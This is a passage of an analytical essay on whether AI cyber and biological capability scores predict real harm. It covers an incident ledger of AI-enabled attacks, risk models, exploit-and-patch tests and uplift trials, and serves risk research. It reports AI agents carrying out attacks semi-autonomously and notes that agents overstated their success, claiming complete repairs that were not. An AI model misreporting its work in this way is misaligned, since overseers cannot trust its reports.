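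Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, including the theft of medical data. A few breaches among hundreds of targets would be a low success rate, although Acronis may have been unable to confirm others. That rate would also apply to the weaker local models. The commercial models' refusals do not contradict high capability scores, because testers often switch safeguards off.

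Evidence of this quality usually depends on an attacker's mistake. OALABS could recover the sessions only because the attacker had put the agents on someone else's server. Skilled groups are more likely to protect or delete their files, so the best-documented cases probably overrepresent careless attackers. An analyst who relied on these cases could underestimate what a skilled group achieves with the same model.

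### The public ledger of attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* is a ledger of cases like these. On 17 November 2026 it had 289 entries, one for each operation. Daniel Miessler, who writes a security newsletter, created it to find out how much attackers were actually using AI. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) acknowledges that the ledger omits some attacks and contains errors about others.

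| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The third column counts attacks in which AI reportedly worked on its own or semi-autonomously. In the other 197 cases, it only assisted a person.

*AI Hacking Incidents* grades the evidence of AI use as confirmed in 146 cases, meaning that a model provider, victim, government or primary investigator stated that the attacker used AI and had evidence such as usage logs or recovered prompts. It grades another 110 cases as strong, which usually means that a credible security firm inferred AI use from traces such as code style, and the remaining 33 as suspected. The confirmed cases include unsuccessful attacks, such as an attempt to deceive an employee of LastPass, a password manager company, with an imitation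 of its chief executive's voice.

Only 57 entries in the ledger have two or more independent publishers, so most entries each rely on a single organisation's account. Only 119 entries name the AI model.

Many entries in the ledger are not intrusions. All five from 2023 involve a faked voice or face, as do at least ten of the 27 from 2024. In two more from 2024, thieves stole access to AI models but did not necessarily use AI to break in. A hacking score doesn't predict whether a cloned voice will persuade an accountant to transfer money. Anyone comparing the ledger with hacking tests should first remove cases like these.

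A single announcement can also noticeably change the early figures. Five of the 27 entries for 2024 are the state-linked groups that Microsoft and OpenAI described that February. If the ledger had counted them as one case, the year's total would have been 23.

Miessler also maintains an index of 154 open-source scaffolds for AI hacking agents. Attackers have used 14 of them in real operations, and seven are linked to confirmed breaches. Testers could run new models in those scaffolds, which would remove one difference between their tests and real attacks.

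### What the rise in reports can confirm

Reports more than doubled from 2025 to 2026, even though the 2026 figure leaves out the last six weeks of the year. Scores rose steeply over the same period, so the ledger might seem to confirm that higher scores lead to more attacks. But the number of reports depends on three things:

reported attacks = real attacks × share detected × share published

An attack counts as detected here only if someone notices it and recognises that AI was involved. Suppose there are 2,000 attacks a year, investigators detect 20 percent of them, and 20 percent of the detected attacks become public. That produces 80 reports. If both shares rise to 30 percent the next year, the same number of attacks produces 180 reports. These shares are invented, but the results are very close to the ledger's totals for 2025 and 2026.

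Nobody knows the real shares. The essay on visibility cites a US Department of Justice finding that victims report only 15 percent of cybercrime to law enforcement, and many never make an attack public. Interest in AI is also growing, and the OECD notes on the home page of its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

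A simple calculation shows what a count can and cannot establish. If attacks happen independently at a steady average rate, the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution. When the average number of reports is λ, the probability of exactly *k* reports is:

P(*k*) = λ<sup>*k*</sup>e<sup>−λ</sup> / *k*!

Suppose that every attack is reported and that there are 40 reports in a year. To compare a true rate of 40 attacks a year with a true rate of 20, divide one probability by the other:

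(40/20)<sup>40</sup> × e<sup>−(40−20)</sup> = 2<sup>40</sup> / e<sup>20</sup> ≈ 2,300

The count favours a rate of 40 by about 2,300 to 1, which is very strong evidence. But it is equally likely whether there are 40 attacks a year, all reported, or 80 attacks a year, half of them reported. Both produce an average of 40 reports a year, so λ is the same and the ratio is exactly 1. More years of data would not help, because they would only make the estimate of that average more precise.

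To separate the two explanations, researchers need independent information about the share of attacks that get reported. Epidemiologists sometimes estimate this kind of share by comparing two lists of cases. Suppose a model provider finds 60 attacks in its logs and a security firm finds 40 through its investigations, with 12 on both lists. The provider has found 12 of the firm's 40 cases, or 30 percent. If its 60 attacks are also 30 percent of the total, there were about 200 attacks. The real number would probably be higher, because clumsy attacks are likely to appear on both lists, while careful ones run on open-weight models may appear on neither.

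The share of reports in which AI did attack work is better evidence than the total number of reports, because a general rise in publicity would increase all kinds of report and leave the share unchanged. From 2025 to 2026, reports of AI doing attack work increased sixfold, from 13 to 79, while reports of AI only assisting rose from 67 to 98. Reporting alone could explain this difference only if attacks in which AI did the work had become about four times as likely to be reported, relative to those in which it only assisted.

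Selective reporting may explain some of the rise, since companies have more reason to publicise a striking autonomous attack than another AI-written email. But a real change in how attackers work more likely explains much of it. The timing also roughly fits, because models became much better at carrying out long attacks between late 2025 and the summer of 2026. The ledger therefore gives moderate support to the claim that attackers began delegating more work as models became capable of it, but much weaker support to the claim that the total number of attacks, or the harm they cause, rises with scores.

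### The missing denominators

A count of harmful events is hard to interpret without a denominator, such as how many times harm could have occurred. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with self-driving cars in the United States. Recorded incidents involving injury or property damage rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. But the cars' estimated mileage more than tripled, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles.

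The researchers tried to do the same for AI-enabled attacks on financial companies with at least 1,000 employees. They wanted to know how many of the attacked companies suffered a data breach, and whether that risk changed between the year ending in October 2024 and the following year. They declined to classify the trend because they could not estimate the number of breaches or the number of attacks well enough.

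Mengesha and colleagues' best source on breaches was Verizon, whose annual reports combine data from investigators, insurers and other organisations. Verizon recorded 117 breaches at large financial companies in the first year and 50 in the second, but breaches across financial companies of all sizes rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues think the fall at large companies was probably noise, partly because different organisations contribute data each year. Verizon also did not know the company's size in about 70 percent of the sector's breaches, so the true number at large companies could have risen or fallen.

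No available source separated breaches that involved AI from those that did not. The researchers counted any use of AI by an attacker and assumed, perhaps correctly, that nearly all sophisticated attacks on the sector now involved some. Under this broad definition, an attacker who used AI to translate an email counts the same as one who had agents run the whole operation, so the count could stay level while AI took over much more of the work.

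The number of attacks was even harder to estimate, because companies usually deal with failed attacks privately. Of the incidents Verizon recorded at large financial companies, about 87 percent were breaches in the first year and about 96 percent in the second. If these records included every failed attack, they would mean that attackers almost always succeed. The researchers estimated that 1,500 to 2,500 companies of this size exist worldwide, but they could not estimate how often these companies were attacked.

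AI incident laws are unlikely to supply the missing data soon. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York had passed laws requiring AI-specific incident reports. None requires the reports to be made public, and New York's does not apply until 2027. Financial regulators may already hold enough data to answer the researchers' question, because banks report breaches to them.

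Different questions about capability scores need different denominators:

| Question | Count | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Do attacks with higher-scoring models succeed more often? | Successful attacks with each model | All attempts with that model against similar defences, including failures |
| Is AI becoming more common in intrusions? | Intrusions with evidence of AI use | All intrusions that investigators examined closely enough to find such evidence |
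| Do more attackers adopt a model when its score is higher? | Attackers using each model | Attackers who could have obtained it |
| Are organisations at greater risk? | Organisations breached with AI's help | Organisations under observation, for a fixed period |

Security firms are well placed to help with the second and fourth questions. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) draws on a customer base of more than 625,000 organisations. In May 2026, Sophos found about a dozen AI agents inside one customer's network, writing malware and testing it against three security products. If Sophos published how many intrusions it investigated each year and how many showed signs of AI, outsiders could calculate a rate. It would need to apply the same criteria to older cases, because otherwise better detection could look like an increase in AI use.

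The essay on visibility offers a promising idea for the first question, which is to lure AI agents into honeypots (decoy systems for attackers) and get them to reveal information about themselves. A honeypot's owner can record failed attempts as well as successful ones and knows exactly what defences each attacker faced. If researchers built a honeypot to the same design as a cyber range, they could compare attackers' success rates with test results on almost the same network.

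## Risk models and studies that connect scores to attacks

Incident records do not yet show how often attacks with a particular AI model succeed, so anyone turning a capability score into a risk estimate has to get those figures elsewhere. The most detailed attempt, led by the research organisation SaferAI, relies on expert judgement. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) describes nine models that convert scores on two hacking benchmarks into expected annual losses in dollars.

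### How the nine models work

Each model covers one type of attack, defined by the attacker, the target and the method. The attackers range from amateurs who redirect company invoices to a top state unit that steals missile designs. The basic formula is the same in every case:

expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by splitting it into ATT&CK tactics, such as initial access and lateral movement, and keeping the ones whose failure would make the whole attack fail. They then multiply the chances of completing each tactic, given that the attacker completed the one before.

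The researchers first estimate every figure for a world in which AI gives attackers no significant help, then estimate how the figures would change if attackers had a model with a given score on Cybench or BountyBench. BountyBench consists of real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The researchers looked at more than 20 benchmarks and rejected most, often because they used multiple-choice questions or relied on AI to grade the answers.

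Few experts could say what a score of 55 percent means for a ransomware gang. The researchers therefore described the hardest task a model could solve and asked experts, for example, how likely a gang with that model would be to get into a company's network. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. Each gave 50 estimates, discussed them with the others and then revised them, a method called a Delphi study.

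The nine experts covered only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists, such as a malware analyst. The researchers also had the model estimate the ransomware scenario so they could compare its answers with the experts' answers.

The conversion from a score to a "hardest task" is rough. The best agent with published task-by-task results on BountyBench had found five of the flaws. The researchers ranked 47 tasks by difficulty and added up the ranks of those five, which came to 113. The ranks of the 14 easiest tasks add up to 105, and including the fifteenth would bring the total above 113. The researchers therefore treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them.

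### One model in numbers

In the ransomware scenario, a gang of about ten people gets into a firm with 75 to 250 employees through a flaw in an internet-facing application. The gang copies the firm's data, encrypts its systems and demands a ransom.

To count the gangs, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 affiliates, the groups and individuals who carry out attacks with ransomware that others supply. They assume that about 200 are ten-person gangs and that 40 percent of those target firms of this size. Of these 80 gangs, they keep the 40 percent that steal and encrypt data, and then the 29 percent that get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten gangs.

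The number of attempts is harder to estimate because gangs do not publish their failures. The researchers estimate about 150 attempts per gang per year from the available staff time, 350 from known victims, and 400 from the income a gang needs to keep its members motivated. They settle on 200, giving most weight to staff time.

Multiplying the chances for each step gives a 6.4 percent chance of success. A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this, and the rest is an average ransom of $550,000 multiplied by the 30 percent of victims who pay. The baseline is therefore:

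10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The table gives the simulated experts' estimates of how the most likely values change with AI. The second column is based on the best scores Murray and colleagues had found by October 2025, including 55 percent on Cybench for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The third is based on a hypothetical model that can reliably solve every task in both benchmarks.

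| Factor | Without AI | AI of October 2025 | AI that saturates both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting data and blocking recovery | 80% | 82% | 84% |
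| Victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Recovery cost | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |

The researchers gave each factor a range instead of a single value and sampled from these ranges 100,000 times. The most likely total was $103 million a year with the AI available in October 2025 and $196 million with AI that saturates the benchmarks.

The first of these totals is almost the same as the $102 million baseline, but this does not show that AI made no difference, because the baseline comes from a simple multiplication and the other two figures are the peaks of very lopsided distributions. Multiplying the most likely values in the same way as the baseline gives about $260 million for the AI of October 2025 and $590 million for AI that saturates the benchmarks. Murray and colleagues do not report these products and consider it statistically unsound to combine most likely values like this. Still,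 the products suggest that several modest improvements can add up to a big increase in losses.

The middle 90 percent of simulated total losses runs from $9 million to $1.7 billion for the AI of October 2025, and from $30 million to $2.9 billion for AI that saturates the benchmarks. An actual loss of $200 million in a year would therefore fit either estimate.

The human experts expected much larger increases in total risk than the simulated experts did, sometimes more than ten times as large. The two groups gave similar probabilities for the steps of an attack but differed on quantities, such as the number of gangs. Some human experts argued that a lack of technical skill was not what kept people out of ransomware, since LockBit, a major operation, required new affiliates to deposit one bitcoin. Others thought newcomers could work without an affiliation by using old, publicly available ransomware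 code. Benchmark scores cannot settle this disagreement, because it concerns how criminals organise themselves.

The AI of October 2025 raised estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. It lowered the estimates for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might slow down or mislead skilled attackers, but part of the fall is probably an artefact, because their ranges were often narrower than the baseline's and so cut off its most expensive outcomes. Murray and colleagues call all these results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

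The scores also went out of date quickly. By November 2025 the best Cybench result was 82 percent. Once a model has saturated both benchmarks, further improvement doesn't change its risk estimate.

### Which estimates real records could test

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparison of the nine models' estimates with the incidents of 2025 and 2026. Some of the estimates could now be at least partly tested.

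| Estimate | Record that could test it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Seized or leaked lists of ransomware affiliates | Which affiliates are ten-person gangs, and which of them use AI |
| Attempts per attacker | None yet for a whole gang; recovered agent sessions cover a few attackers | A full year's attempts, including failures |
| Chance of success at each step | Investigators' case files, which can show where an attack stopped | Attacks that failed before anyone investigated |
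| Ransom and share of victims who pay | Cryptocurrency payments and negotiators' records | Whether AI affected the outcome |
| Recovery cost | Surveys of victims and insurance claims | Whether AI affected the cost |
| Change in each figure due to AI | None yet | Similar attacks with and without a known model |

The harm estimates have the best evidence. Sophos surveys thousands of organisations about their recovery costs, and Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimates total ransom payments. Murray and colleagues used Chainalysis's total to roughly check their baseline, which describes a world without AI. If every affiliate earned as much per person as the gangs in the model, ransom payments worldwide would come to about $600 million a year. Chainalysis reported $813 million for 2024, which is reasonably close, but the check covers only ransoms and doesn't test the effect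 of AI.

The number of attempts is harder to check against real records. LockBit had roughly 2,500 victims over four years, or about three per affiliate per year. Murray and colleagues treat an affiliate as one person, so a ten-person gang would have 30 to 40 victims a year. If an affiliate were a whole gang, that gang would have only about three. The baseline implies about 13 successful attacks per gang, which is between the two. Anyone looking for an effect of AI would first need to find out whether an affiliate is one person or a whole gang.

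Even good data on losses would not directly test the risk models' estimates of losses from AI-enabled attacks, because every attacker in those models uses AI and has full access to its hacking abilities. If losses were below the estimate, the experts might have overestimated the AI, few gangs might have used it, or safeguards might have worked. The risk models also leave out new defences that companies adopt in response to AI. A fair test would require recording how many gangs used AI and which AI models they had, then rerunning the estimate with those figures.

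Researchers have begun to test the simulated experts, but not against real attacks. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) compares panels of them with known benchmark results and with human experts, and describes the findings as encouraging. These comparisons show whether AI could replace a human panel at lower cost, but both kinds of panel might be wrong about real attackers.

SaferAI's *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* lists incident reports and usage logs as possible inputs, but the first version of its models uses only benchmarks. SaferAI says it is working on adding incident trackers and cyber ranges. A critic argued in the discussion below the post that experts should estimate total damage directly, because the factors affect one another. For example, if an attack becomes very profitable, more criminals will try it, and companies that lose money will improve their defences. SaferAI agreed that the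 models' biggest drawback was probably that they are static, but replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that splitting up the estimate shows where experts disagree.

Splitting up the estimate also helps when checking it against real events, because an estimate of total damage can be right by accident. For example, the number of gangs might be too high and the harm per attack too low. Comparing each factor with real-world data on that factor would expose both errors. But the critic is right that accurate factors would not guarantee an accurate total if the model ignored the links between them.

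Some forecasts of total damage can be checked by a set date. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* reports that experts' median estimate of the chance of at least one worm (a program that spreads by itself) causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that the AI capability behind such attacks became widely available. The sample was small, and the outcome can't be used to test this conditional forecast if the capability did not become widely available that year.

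One year's result would be weak evidence in any case. Suppose the chance of a $10 billion worm in a given year is 5 percent without the capability and 15 percent with it. A year without such a worm would be only slightly more likely under the lower figure, at 95 percent compared with 85 percent. A year with one would be three times as likely under the higher figure.

### Adding incident evidence to a Bayesian network

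In January 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley proposed a way of combining test scores with other evidence in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. The paper criticises AI companies' thresholds for relying on capability tests or narrow threat scenarios with little connection to empirical evidence. It argues that thresholds should be quantitative, so that a company can tell when it is approaching one. Few current thresholds are quantitative, but one set by the AI company Magic refers to a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure by at least 90%.

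The proposal uses Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of uncertain quantities. Arrows show which quantities influence others, and each possible value has a probability. Analysts base these probabilities on benchmarks, red teaming (testers acting as attackers) and other evaluations, and can update the network as new information arrives. Incident reports would inform the parts of the network that represent attackers' actions and the effects on victims.

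An example with invented numbers shows how this could work for phishing, the subject of the proposal's case study. Suppose that after testing a model, analysts are 90 percent sure it can run effective phishing campaigns. If it can, attackers have a 50 percent chance of adopting it widely, and they won't adopt it widely otherwise. The chance that phishing losses rise sharply is 80 percent with wide adoption and 20 percent without it.

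A year then passes with no sharp rise in attacks. By Bayes' rule, the probability of wide adoption falls from 45 to 17 percent, while the probability that the model is capable falls only from 90 to 85 percent. The lack of a rise is mostly evidence against wide adoption, because low adoption would explain it whether or not the model was capable.

The result depends on the probabilities that analysts assume. If they had been certain that attackers would adopt any capable model, the same quiet year would have reduced their confidence in the model's capability much more. A network therefore makes assumptions about adoption visible, but analysts still need evidence about adoption.

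Murray and colleagues also use Bayesian networks, but simplify them to run from a score to expected harm. The simplified networks cannot calculate, for instance, how success at one step changes the chance of success at another. To use evidence from a new intrusion, the researchers would first have to revise the individual estimates.

### Tests on flaws that nobody had published

One weakness of the benchmarks behind these risk estimates is that models may have seen the answers. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, October 2026) avoided this by testing AI agents on five pieces of software with no public description of the flaw or its repair. Four contained real flaws that the researchers had investigated, some still unpatched, and the fifth was a protocol variant they had built themselves. They asked agents either to exploit each flaw or to repair it without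 breaking the software. Programs that the researchers had written and reviewed graded the results from 0 to 1.

Claude Opus 5 had the highest average attack score, at 0.60. GLM-5.3 scored 0.59, Qwen3.8 Max 0.53, Kimi K3 0.52 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.13. The order is surprising because GPT-5.6 Sol had finished AISI's range The Last Ones in seven of ten attempts and Kimi K3 in only one. Safeguards don't obviously explain GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, since another OpenAI configuration, which the researchers accessed through the company's cyber-access programme, also scored 0.13.

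The models ran in different scaffolds, and five environments are too few to rank them reliably. Even so, the reversal is a reason for caution about any risk model that represents an AI's hacking ability with one or two scores. An analyst would rate GPT-5.6 Sol as the greater threat based on the range results, but Kimi K3 based on these.

Attack scores were higher than repair scores in three of the five environments and lower in the other two. The researchers also tested three agents on 209 publicly known memory-safety flaws. The GPT-5.5 agent exploited 201 and repaired 178, and the Claude Opus 4.7 agent exploited 167 and repaired 120. The GPT-5.3-Codex agent exploited 161 and repaired 175, a difference that could be due to chance. The public and nonpublic tasks differed in difficulty and scoring, so the gap between their results does not measure how much models benefited from having seen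 published flaws.

The "subsequent attacks" in the study's subtitle took place in the laboratory, and Heldt and colleagues did not link any test result to a real intrusion. One AI agent repaired the software and another attacked the repaired version, often over several rounds. The attacking agent could read the defender's changes, much as the attackers in the campaign that Google reported in November used software updates to find the flaws those updates fixed.

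The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code and moved first. The attacker also won if a patch broke the software, so some of these wins may not have involved bypassing a patch. The researchers examined only five rounds in enough detail to tell what had happened to the patch. In one of them, the patch stopped the original exploit, but the attacker then read the patch and found a way around it.

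A separate measure, which is easier to interpret, is how often another exploit succeeded once the original had stopped working. This happened in 92 of 524 test intervals (about 18 percent), although many of the intervals came from the same sessions and some involved unfinished repairs. Agents also overstated their success. In nine of the 12 nonpublic repair records where the agent reported a complete repair and the score was known, the repair did not earn full marks.

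These results are relevant to defense, which the nine risk models leave out. If companies used AI to repair flaws faster but a fair share of the repairs failed against a second exploit, faster patching would reduce losses by less than expected. To connect the tests with real attacks, researchers could track these flaws after public disclosure and check whether attackers more often used the ones that agents had exploited.

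### Attackers' adoption and impact

Lukošiūtė and Swanda would object to treating even a perfect test of this kind as a measure of risk, because it leaves out adoption by attackers and the impact of their attacks. Besides the phishing figures, they cite an example from image recognition. A 2013 paper helped start research into adversarial examples, which are images altered so that an AI system misreads them. More than 7,700 works that cite the paper discuss such attacks on image classifiers.

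Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of criminals causing harm in a working system with the mathematical method that most of this research studies. Although it worked in the laboratory, people who wanted to fool a camera used simpler methods, such as wearing a mask.

They propose estimating impact from three things: who would use the capability, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible and whether it lets many more people attack. AI-written phishing emails rate low on the last two because people could already write such emails and a phishing campaign still needs infrastructure and expertise. They applied the same reasoning to attackers who ask a chatbot technical questions. The models they tested usually complied and were moderately accurate, but the researchers judged the risk only moderate because such help gives attackers limited advantages.

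Swanda is also a co-author of the nine risk models, which partly meet this criticism by including the number of attackers and the harm they cause. But the models assume that those attackers use AI. The effect of this assumption can be seen in phishing, which had the largest estimated increase in risk of the nine scenarios with the AI of October 2025, even though phishing figures for 2023 showed no clear rise after ChatGPT's release. The estimate could still be right, since the AI of 2025 was much better, but it describes what attackers could gain from AI, not how many have started using it.

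For some time, the evidence on adoption supported Lukošiūtė and Swanda. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026) reports that participants at an expert meeting broadly agreed that attackers' adoption of AI had been "incremental, not transformative". Phishing, stolen credentials and known flaws were still effective and profitable, so attackers had little reason to change. That support weakened over the rest of 2026, as reports of attacks in which AI did the work rose to 79 by mid-November. The argument that a score leaves out adoption still holds, but we can no longer safely assume that adoption is low.

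### Decisions before there are attacks to study

The strongest reply to Lukošiūtė and Swanda is that evidence about adoption comes too late to inform the decision to release a model. Attackers have to get the model before anyone can observe what they do with it, and a developer that has published an open-weight model cannot take it back. A model that cannot help with an attack adds no harm however many attackers adopt it, so an upper limit on what a model can do also limits the extra harm attackers could do with it, even when nobody can predict their behaviour.

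Anthropic, for example, made such a decision about Claude Mythos Preview. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and limited access to a few major technology companies. Anthropic had test results but no record of attacks using the model, and waiting for one would have meant giving attackers access.

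This reply works only if the test result is close to the model's real limit. Attackers may get more out of a model than testers did, so a developer that relies on a low score needs a margin of safety. Withholding a high-scoring model also deprives defenders of a tool that could help them find and fix flaws.

SaferAI cites a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors as a precedent for estimating risk before there are many outcomes. Critics attacked the study's probabilities, and the US nuclear regulator partly rejected its findings in 1979. But the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk of an accident than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on. The Three Mile Island accident, four years after the study, began with such minor events. The accident supported the study's finding about the sources of risk, but a single accident could not show whether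 its probabilities were right.

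## Why biological risk estimates lack the same check

The main worry about AI and biology is that a model could help someone make and release a dangerous pathogen. Developers estimate this risk much as they estimate cyber risk, by testing models and using the results to infer what harm might follow. People who doubt a cyber score can check it against hundreds of reported attacks, but for a biological score they can only look at more tests or ask experts who have seen the same tests.

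Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists three main ways of testing models for dangerous uses: automated tests, expert red-teaming, and uplift trials that compare people with and without AI. In biology, estimating harm from test results relies heavily on forecasts.

### Tests of knowledge

The Virology Capabilities Test, a widely used automated test, has 279 questions about practical problems in a virology laboratory. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, leaving out explicitly hazardous material. Experts scored only 21.1 percent on the 107 questions that don't require images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

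Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of experts at troubleshooting laboratory work of this kind. According to Section 2 of public notes on its system card, Claude Mythos Preview scored about 57 percent on the test in 2026. The experts scored 21.1 percent, though possibly on different questions.

A high score shows that a model can give advice a beginner would otherwise need from an experienced colleague, but not that the beginner could follow it. *ABC-Bench* (2026) is a little closer to real work because it has AI agents complete multi-step biology tasks with software tools. The leading models matched or exceeded human experts. In a separate demonstration, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to complete a standard procedure. Robots could reduce the need for hands-on skill, but one routine procedure is a small part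 of making a weapon.

### A trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether beginners can put such advice into practice. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial in the summer of 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

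The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. They received safety training, but nobody taught them how to use the laboratory or told them which materials to choose. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though no difference was statistically significant in the full sample. It also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues later pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Models often gave wrong answers on one of the harder tasks, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

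A trial of this size can detect a very large effect but not a modest one. By the usual standards, researchers need roughly 50 or 60 people in each group to detect a rise in the success rate from 5 to 25 percent, and well over 400 to detect a rise from 5 to 10 percent. The result is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make large numbers of beginners competent, but poor evidence about whether they doubled the small number who succeed.

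*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts this trial with a computer-based one, in which novices worked on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The computer-based trial had 57 novices and used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), so better models are unlikely to explain the difference between the two results. Someone who had seen only the computer-based result could easily have expected AI to help far more in the laboratory than it did.

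This is the closest biology has come to a check of predictive validity, and the computer-based tests predicted poorly. But the outcome measured was success at a harmless stand-in for weapons work. Researchers use such stand-ins because, as Bengio and colleagues explain, a realistic study of AI help with weapons could violate national security laws or the Biological Weapons Convention. AISI doesn't face this legal barrier when it builds a company network and lets a model steal from it.

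### Expert red-teaming

Developers also ask specialists how much a model could help someone who already has skills. For its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had experts test how useful the model was across the whole process of developing a weapon. Their median rating was 2 out of 4, described as a "force multiplier", and no expert gave the highest rating, according to *Claude Mythos Preview*, another page of the notes on the card. The model gave specific information that saved experts time, but it was weaker at producing new ideas and judging which plans were feasible.

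Anthropic also ran trials with biologists who had PhD-level training but no weapons expertise. In one, participants planned a catastrophic scenario. *CB Threat Models*, from the same notes, reports that expert graders found no plan that was both highly uplifted by the model and credibly executable.

In these exercises, specialists judge whether a model's help is impressive and a plan is believable. Nobody carries out the plan, so nobody learns whether the graders were right. The ratings also have no natural unit. A model rated 3 is presumably more dangerous than a model rated 2, but we have no record of attacks to estimate how many more it would lead to.

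Developers are finding these judgements harder to make. Anthropic described its verdict on Claude Mythos 5 as "much less clear" than its verdicts on earlier models, and thinks the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic later concluded, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 still could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that this conclusion depends mostly on red-teaming in which the models did not show good strategic judgement or expert-level ideas.

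If a later model does well in the same exercises, Anthropic will have little other evidence to argue that the model is safe. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

### Forecasts

Forecasters try to estimate the chance of a disaster from a capability score. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 people with strong forecasting records to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, deliberately or by accident.

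In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the chance at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but o3 had reached it by April 2025.

A later survey suggests that reaching the score changed opinions less than those answers implied. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues questioned 77 people after o3's result, and the median estimate for a similar disaster was again 0.3 percent. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But if a test score really made an epidemic five times as likely, one would expect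 the second survey to show some sign of it.

Parry and colleagues also asked people to predict the results of the Active Site trial, and these forecasts could be wrong in a way that everyone would notice:

| | Completed core tasks without AI | Completed core tasks with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, all participants | 12% | 27% |
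| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest and the virologists did worst, although the groups were small. After learning the results, 65 participants gave new estimates of the chance of a large outbreak in 2028. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent.

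Within months, the trial exposed an error in the first set of forecasts, but it could not show whether 0.3 or 0.2 percent was the better estimate of the chance of an outbreak. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls calibration against real outcomes a key unresolved challenge, and in biology there may be no such outcomes for a very long time.

### The record of biological attacks

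Biological attacks were rare before AI, and most did little physical harm. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a count of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 and 24 other biological crimes between 1990 and 2015. Many were hoaxes or threats. Among the 42 incidents, only the 2001 anthrax letters caused deaths, killing five people. The 24 crimes caused one death.

Counts vary with the definition. *From pandemics to preparedness* cites only 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents over a longer period, from 1970 to 2019. *How Prepared Are We for Possible Bioterrorist Attacks* recounts one of the best-known cases, from 1984, when members of the Rajneeshee cult spread salmonella in restaurants and shops in Oregon.

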